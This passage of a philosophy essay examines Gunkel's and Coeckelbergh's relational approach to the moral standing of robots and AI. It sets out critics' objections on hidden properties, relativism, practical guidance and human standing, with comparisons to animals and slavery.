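In 2021 Coeckelbergh based a proposal on this weak standing, which he calls indirect. His model is Kant's remark that a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn a living for him does the dog no wrong but damages his own humane qualities. Coeckelbergh argues that a robot should have indirect standing if any one of four conditions holds. The first is that others would rightly see a person who mistreats the robot as vicious. The second is that somebody is attached to the robot, so that hitting a patient's care robot, for example, shows disrespect for the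 patient. The third is that the robot is a partner in worthwhile play or work, as a guide dog is for a blind person. The fourth is that somebody seriously doubts whether the robot has moral standing, in which case he thinks caution is wiser.

Unlike the other arguments, the argument from doubt concerns a robot's direct standing. Treating a robot as if it had no standing of its own is a mistake only if it has some, so the risk Coeckelbergh wants people to avoid is that of wronging the robot itself. Much the same worry leads Sebo to act on probabilities.

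Coeckelbergh also applies the four conditions to animals. When we are unsure whether an octopus has feelings, the conditions might affect whether it lives or dies. He applies them to humans too, imagining someone who has learned from propaganda to despise a group of people but begins to doubt the propaganda on meeting one of them. In these cases, he presents indirect standing as an addition to any direct standing the animal or person has. He thinks most people now rightly accept a direct argument for dogs' moral standing, but he cannot see how a robot could have direct standing and leaves it to others to show that it could.

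### Gunkel on rights, persons and things

Gunkel had rejected a similar argument three years before. In *Robot Rights* (2018), he asks separately whether robots can have rights and whether they should, which allows four positions. Ignas Kalpokas describes them in his review for the LSE. Some people think robots neither can nor should have rights, because they are tools. Others think robots will be able to have rights, and should, once they become conscious and autonomous. A third group points out that the law can give rights to anything, but argues that people should avoid building machines to which they would feel obligated. The fourth group thinks robots cannot have rights in themselves but should receive them anyway, because people love them and treat them as social beings.

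Gunkel dismisses this last view as "moral sentimentalism" that uses others for the sake of human feelings. His charge would also apply to Coeckelbergh's argument about the patient's care robot, which protects the robot because the patient is fond of it. Protecting a robot for its owner's sake misses what matters if the robot might be an other, but if it could not be one, the owner's sake is the only reason to protect it. With Coeckelbergh's version, a nurse at least knows what to do with the robot on the patient's bed.

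Gunkel again turns to Levinas for an alternative. He writes that people meet any other entity first in relation to themselves, and that the question is how it comes to appear before me and "how I decide" to respond. Decision was still central to his approach six years after Coeckelbergh's review. Kalpokas objects that the approach remains anthropocentric because it needs a human being to have the encounter. This objection seems too quick, because human beings can only ask what they owe to others from a human perspective, and doing so does not make them the standard for who has moral standing. Kalpokas also says that the book leaves the question of robot rights essentially unsolved, as Gunkel openly acknowledges.

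In *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), Gunkel rejects the choice between person and thing. Western law divides the world, roughly, into persons, who can hold rights, and things, which persons can own. A robot is an artefact and so a thing, but it talks and seems socially present, as persons do. According to the description by the book's publisher, Penguin Random House, Gunkel refuses to force robots into either category and wants to reformulate the whole system. Safdari's (2023) review explains that he wants to return to the "Thing" with a capital T, which is not the opposite of a person. Gunkel calls it "a monstrous excrescence" that escapes existing concepts.

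Animals are good evidence for Gunkel's complaint, perhaps better than robots. A dog is generally its owner's property, yet cruelty laws protect it from its owner, so the law already treats it as more than an ordinary thing without making it a person. The phrase "a moral and legal ontology" in the subtitle of Gunkel's book is harder to reconcile with the approach he shares with Coeckelbergh. Coeckelbergh had insisted in 2012 that the relational approach must not become a rival moral ontology, and Gunkel had praised him for it.

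### One approach in 2025

In their 2025 chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that they "largely agree" on what a relational approach means and "partly come at it from different theoretical angles". They write that Gunkel is the one who uses the language of otherness, which he extends to robots and AI to provoke discussion, while Coeckelbergh has put less emphasis on the standing of machines and more on the conditions under which people ascribe it. This account is accurate but understates their differences, because it omits Coeckelbergh's doubt that robots could be others and his arguments for indirect standing.

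| | Gunkel | Coeckelbergh |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The other who confronts me | What must be in place before people ascribe moral status |
| Main authors used | Levinas, Derrida | Kant, Heidegger, Wittgenstein |
| Role of decision | People decide how to respond and must answer for it | People influence standing only in part, because it grows |
| Animals | Can take on a face, though philosophers have excluded them as machines | Can take on a face, and are a more urgent concern than robots |
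| Robots | Might be others, and fit neither "person" nor "thing" | Probably not others, but may deserve protection indirectly |

They have also moved closer together. In 2012, Gunkel dismissed the idea that society constructs moral agents and patients. Yet the 2025 chapter treats moral status as socially constructed, and uses his later books to argue that the roles AI systems play in human society can and should determine their standing. Coeckelbergh has put his name to a text in which people "always and already decide" who counts. Both have also looked outside Western philosophy. Coeckelbergh has considered what a robot would be like if it were embedded in the culture of Ubuntu, an African tradition that understands persons through their relations with others. Gunkel has drawn on indigenous traditions that include machines among our kin.

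Neither Gunkel nor Coeckelbergh accepts Sebo's case for AI welfare, but they give different reasons for keeping the question open. Gunkel opposes ruling out in advance that machines might have moral status, or that "we might need them to have" it. The second possibility allows for moral status that serves human purposes, which is surprising because Gunkel had objected to using others for the sake of human feelings. Coeckelbergh argues that calling an AI system "just a machine" overlooks how culture and ways of speaking have shaped what people see in it.

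Suppose a company plans to shut down a chatbot that some users love. On Coeckelbergh's indirect arguments, their attachment gives the company a reason to hesitate, and the company owes that hesitation to the users. Gunkel's approach leaves open whether the company might also owe something to the chatbot.

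## Objections: hidden properties, relativism and practical guidance

The users who love that chatbot do so partly because it remembers what they told it last week, answers at once, and was designed to sound as if it cared. Several critics think such facts undermine the relational approach, because they show that the relations it puts before properties depend partly on properties themselves.

### The return of properties

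Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, calls the approach "a camouflaged variety of the properties-based approach". He argues that how people relate to others depends on what those others are like, and that designers now give robots the features that invite social relations. His example is Paro, the robot seal. Someone who grows fond of their own Paro may owe something to that one but nothing to an identical one in the shop. If every Paro has moral standing because people can form relationships with it, then the property that matters is being easy to form a relationship with.

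In their 2025 chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also quote two milder critics. Abootaleb Safdari calls Coeckelbergh's version "superficial" because it risks returning to the approach it was meant to replace. Sven Nyholm thinks Gunkel is probably right that people don't usually establish the facts about others first and then work out how to treat them. But he denies that this makes properties, especially mental ones, unimportant to what treatment is appropriate.

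Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never wanted to do without properties. They cite the legal scholar Joshua Gellers, who noticed that Coeckelbergh had left room as early as 2010 for properties as they appear to people within a relationship. They reject the usual order, in which properties come first. On their account, people respond to another being and afterwards "find" in it the properties that they believe made them respond. They turn Sætra's phrase against him, calling the properties approach a camouflaged variety of relationalism.

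This is often right as a description of how people make up their minds. The family that raised Wilber did not decide how to treat him by studying pig neurology. Agreement about a property also doesn't settle how people behave. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) remark that nobody really disputes that pigs are sentient, but "it doesn't do them much good". Sætra therefore goes too far if he means that properties alone determine relations, since the pig in the kitchen and the pig in the barn have the same properties but different relations with people.

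But the order in which reasons occur to someone is a poor guide to whether they are good. A woman who pulls a drowning child from a pond may think only afterwards that the child would have died, but that is still why she was right to jump in. People also discover things that they could not have projected. Appel and Elwood's hermit crabs could have turned out to respond to harm in the same way whatever else they stood to lose, and an experimenter's sympathy could not have changed the result.

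Gunkel and Coeckelbergh base the stronger claim, that properties do not justify the response either, on Kant's view that nobody can know things in themselves. But Kant thought people could be right or wrong about things as they appear, and he counted physics as knowledge of that kind. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say only that their reading is "just as likely" as Sætra's and perhaps more honest, which gives someone who holds the other view little reason to give it up. Repeating the point about order does not answer Nyholm, who had already granted it.

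Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would do better to develop the remark they take from Gellers. Someone who lives with a dog learns to recognize signs of fear that a stranger might miss. The owner then comes to know and care about the fear through the relationship, but the fear itself justifies leaving the dog alone. Gellers has gone some way in this direction. According to Sætra, he thinks a relational approach has to be combined with attention to properties. Such a position would keep most of what *Facing Animals* says about kitchens and barns, but Singer could accept much of it too.

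### Does anything go?

Sætra also questions which relationships would confer moral standing. In the film *Cast Away*, a man stranded on an island befriends a volleyball, and small children form similar attachments to their security blankets. If a person's own sense of a relationship is enough, the ball and the blanket have moral standing. Otherwise, somebody must judge which relationships count, and Sætra asks who that would be and what criteria they would use.

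Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, makes the same kind of argument about pencils. He likes good pencils and feels responsible for them, so if feeling responsible for something gives it moral standing, his pencils have it. Replacing "I" with "we" doesn't help. A society of pencil-worshippers could ask visitors to treat its pencils with respect, but the visitors need not conclude that pencils count morally, just as they would not conclude that red-haired women don't count because some society thinks so. Müller concludes that "anything goes" on the relational approach, since nobody could be mistaken about who has moral standing and no society could make moral progress. He says his pencils are due respect because he himself counts morally, which gives them a "derived moral status". This is similar to the indirect standing that protects a patient's robot in Coeckelbergh's account.

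Levinas would reject Müller's first premise. On his account, the other's demand reaches me whether or not I feel responsible, so a callous person can fail to answer it. But Gunkel makes himself vulnerable to the argument when he writes that standing depends on how "we decide" to respond.

Kęstutis Mosakas similarly complains that without guiding principles people get "bogged down in a sea of relative judgements" (quoted in Barrow 2022, *Thinking unwise*). Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that "relative" need not mean "without standards". They cite Robert Scott, who wrote in 1967 that relativism describes circumstances in which people have to establish standards together and keep renewing them. They take the term "ethical pluralism" from Charles Ess, who writes on digital media ethics. It refers to a position between relativism and absolutism, in which cultures share norms but interpret and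 apply them differently. They also draw on the "perspectivism" of the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, who holds that people always formulate truth from a particular position. People then have to take responsibility for these differences in perspective and their consequences.

Ess's kind of pluralism suits some disagreements well. For example, two societies may agree that the dead deserve respect, though one buries them and the other burns them. Disputes about moral standing are usually different. A slave-owner and an abolitionist may agree that nobody should sell a person's children, and on what that rule requires, but disagree about whether it covers slaves. Mosakas sees a further difficulty, which Barrow takes up. Pluralists normally start from several basic values, but Gunkel is suspicious of any fixed set. He would have to explain which standards carry more authority, and doing so would give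 him the kind of fixed criterion he set out to avoid.

### Moral standing as something people do with words

Coeckelbergh gave a fuller answer in 2023. He starts from J. L. Austin's work on performative utterances, such as marriage vows. John Searle later built on Austin's idea in a theory of social institutions, which uses the formula "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper counts as money in trade because people collectively accept it as such. Coeckelbergh applies this to moral standing. On his account, the people who declared that all human beings have rights helped create a social fact that anyone can now appeal to when a government violates those rights.

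Declaring an entity's moral standing once is not enough, however. Judith Butler argued that people produce gender by repeating acts, both gestures and words, and Coeckelbergh thinks the same holds for moral standing. Human rights mean nothing in practice if nobody reaffirms them in particular cases, such as a refugee's. The moral standing of animals also has to be reaffirmed in particular cases, such as when an animal is abused.

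Coeckelbergh distinguishes two versions of the view. The weak version explains how moral standing becomes a social fact and leaves open whether the being in question deserves it. On the strong version, moral standing is nothing more than a social fact. Coeckelbergh doubts that the weak version is stable, because if people can know about moral standing only through language, it is hard to say where the influence of language stops. He leans towards the strong version and accepts that it involves a form of cultural relativism. But he denies that individuals can therefore assign moral standing however they like, because a social fact, like money, constrains them whatever they privately think. He expects that if someone announced today that some human beings have no moral standing, most people would ignore the claim because it no longer makes sense to them.

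In her reply, *Is moral status done with words?* (2024), Gorr attributes two claims to Coeckelbergh: that to say a being has moral status is to declare that it does, and that a successful declaration makes it so. She argues against the second that a single declaration will probably fail, because it doesn't fit the conventions of moral discussion. A registrar has the authority to marry a couple, but it is hard to think who could have the authority to give lobsters moral status. Where a whole society already recognises a being's status, she thinks declarations are an unnecessary and implausible explanation of it. Dogs seem to support her view, since people came to care about them without anyone declaring that they should. This part of her argument fits Coeckelbergh's earlier view, that moral standing grows, better than his later one.

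Gorr objects that the first claim leaves little room for real disagreement. If one person says that lobsters count and another says that they don't, both seem to be making claims about lobsters, and at most one of them is right. If both are issuing declarations, they are more like two people trying to give a boat different names. Gorr proposes treating such statements as assertions, which can be true or false. Coeckelbergh could accept that people make assertions and also do something by making them, since he says as much about Singer's *Animal Liberation*, a book of arguments that changed how many readers thought about their food. He can easily give this reply on the weak version, but on the strong version he still has to say what the assertions are about, other than what the society already accepts.

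### A critic in a slave society

The dispute matters most when a whole society agrees on something terrible. Coeckelbergh's reassurance that some claims no longer make sense depends on the period, since in Odysseus's world it would have made no sense to say that slave-girls had moral standing.

A relational critic living in a slave society could point out that people drew the line between free and slave, and ask who benefits from it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh consider this a strength of their approach because it reveals how powerful groups have dictated who counts. Such criticism can weaken a line that everyone took to be natural. But on Coeckelbergh's account, people also made universal human rights, so showing that people drew a line does not show that they drew it in the wrong place.

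The critic could also call slaves persons, and treat them as persons, until others did the same. On the strong version, her statement would become true only when enough people accepted it. Until then, the slave-owner would be right about the slaves' moral standing. But when she calls slavery an injustice, she means that he is wrong even if most people agree with him. Coeckelbergh admits that what most people believe is not necessarily right, but he can consistently say this only on the weak version.

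A critic of slavery in a slaveholding society can argue best from the relations themselves. Owners talk to their slaves, blame them for disobedience and trust them with children, which nobody does with a plough. She can tell the owners that they already respond to slaves as people and refuse to admit it. This is a serious criticism, and it is close to Levinas. It works less well for pigs, because a society that keeps them in closed barns and encounters them as pork has few such responses to point to. To argue that those pigs still have moral standing, the critic needs a reason that does not depend on how the society treats them, and their suffering is the obvious candidate.

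Singer can appeal to suffering in both societies. An owner who grants that slaves suffer but denies that their suffering matters rejects a moral premise that no experiment can prove, and Müller doesn't prove it either. Still, Singer can say that the owner was mistaken even before anyone thought so. A relational critic who wants to say the same must fall back on the weak version, and then needs another theory to explain what the mistake was.

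### Practical guidance

Barrow objects that the relational approach offers no practical guidance because it works case by case. He gives the example of Jibo, a home robot whose makers advertised it as something between a thing and a member of the family. He asks on what grounds Jibo's owners could condemn a stranger who mistreats it but has no relationship with it or them. He also discusses Boomer, a military robot to which a group of soldiers gave a funeral and two medals. To soldiers elsewhere, Boomer was one of many identical machines. When two people's relationships with the same entity conflict, the relational approach provides no way to decide whose response to follow, whereas under a properties approach the entity either has moral standing or doesn't.

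The long argument over lobsters shows that this contrast is too neat. Determining what gives a being moral status is also a different task from deciding what to do. John-Stewart Gordon drew this distinction when criticizing another theory, as Showler (2024) reports in *Putting the Pragmatic Account of Moral Status to Work*. Singer's principle explains what gives a rat in the kitchen moral status, but the householder must still work out much of what to do about it.

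Barrow's argument is strongest against the view that each person's relationship with an entity determines its moral standing for that person. It is weaker against Coeckelbergh, who thinks a culture's language and practices shape moral standing. On his view, a stranger who kicks a dog cannot excuse himself by saying that he had never met it. But a culture has no settled practice for something as new as Jibo, and people most want guidance about new entities.

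Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, try to supply it with a scheme for sorting people's dealings with AI systems into four tiers:

| Tier | Kind of relation | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Using a tool, such as a search engine | The ordinary duties of designers to users |
| 1 | The system adapts to the user, as recommendation programs do | Openness about how it adapts |
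| 2 | It remembers the user and adjusts its emotional tone | Designers answer for the attachments that result |
| 3 | Its makers present it as a companion | "Graduated moral consideration" |

Pasandi and Pasandi put LaMDA, the Google chatbot that the engineer Blake Lemoine declared sentient in 2022, in tier 2. Lemoine and Google argued over whether the program was conscious. Pasandi and Pasandi think that a review during its development would have shown how months of conversation could lead someone to Lemoine's conclusion.

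This is the most practical version of the relational approach so far, and a regulator could use parts of it. It also concedes a good deal to the critics, because one of its four principles makes moral consideration proportional to what a system can do, including how well it adapts and maintains a relationship, and these capacities are properties. Even in tier 3, the argument rests on the power that a system designed to create attachment has over a user who becomes attached. That power is a good reason to protect the user, but it doesn't show that anyone has obligations to the program.

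Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, criticize both the properties and relational approaches and propose the continuity of a relationship as the main standard for robots' moral status. This standard might rule out a passing fondness, but it would not rule out the security blanket, which a child may keep for years.

### Human-centredness and the wider world

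Barrow's other charge, that Gunkel leaves humans as "judge and jury" over everyone else, is close to the objections of Coeckelbergh and Kalpokas. Sætra makes a version that is harder to answer. He separates the belief that only humans matter from the belief that other things matter because humans value them. He agrees that the relational approach avoids the first belief but argues that it keeps the second, since it bases a robot's moral standing on how people perceive and treat it, regardless of what happens inside it. If a crab is in pain, by contrast, its pain does not depend on how anyone sees the crab.

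In *Not Relational Enough?*, Puzio (2024) thinks the remedy is more attention to relations. She calls Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's approach only modestly relational, an "as-if properties approach", because they still start from human properties and ask whether a robot appears to have them. Her own "eco-relational" approach, named from the Greek word for house, includes everything that lives in the house with us. She argues that what humans are and do already depends on animals and technology, so ethics should take them into account from the start. She also draws on sub-Saharan African ideas of a "web of life", in which even a river counts because other lives depend on it.

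This extends concern to beings that nobody will ever befriend, such as shrimps. It also makes choices harder. Farmers, fish and a town downstream may all depend on one river, but their connection doesn't determine who should get the water in a drought. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh welcome the extension to the environment, where one finds no sentience in mountains and rivers, but they acknowledge that the approach has yet to be applied to climate change.

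### What happens to human standing

If moral standing arises in relations, human standing presumably does too. Some philosophers welcome this, because standards based on human abilities tend to leave some humans out. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's theory illustrates this problem. They adopt the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that a person is someone with two "moral powers". One is the ability to understand fair terms for living with others and to act on them, and the other is the ability to form and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that feels nothing could in principle be a person, although they think no present system has these powers.

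This properties approach avoids some of the usual doubts about other minds, since nobody has to find out whether the machine feels anything. But Rawls made the two powers the condition for being a full and equal member of society in questions of justice, and a newborn has not developed either power, while some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will. Relational accounts handle these cases better, because families and carers treat these people as full members without testing them first. Singer's standard also includes them if they can suffer.

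*Dangerous liaisons* (2025) raises a problem for relational accounts of human standing. People often relate to others in morally mistaken ways, and companies design social AI to trigger the responses people normally have to humans and animals. Someone may come to feel more for a chatbot than for a neighbour, and if moral standing depends only on such responses, it is hard to say why the neighbour has the stronger claim. The article concludes that a relational account needs further grounds for distinguishing relations in which people rightly ascribe moral status from other relations. This is Nyholm's objection applied to human standing, and human beings are at risk if it cannot be answered.

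A disabled woman whose relatives have left her in an institution and stopped visiting has lost most of her relationships. Coeckelbergh can reply that human rights still cover her, because they are a social fact and do not depend on anyone's affection. But if the staff then ignore those rights for years and no one objects, his point about repetition explains only why the rights do her no good, not why the staff are wronging her. They can wrong her only if they still owe her what they have stopped giving.
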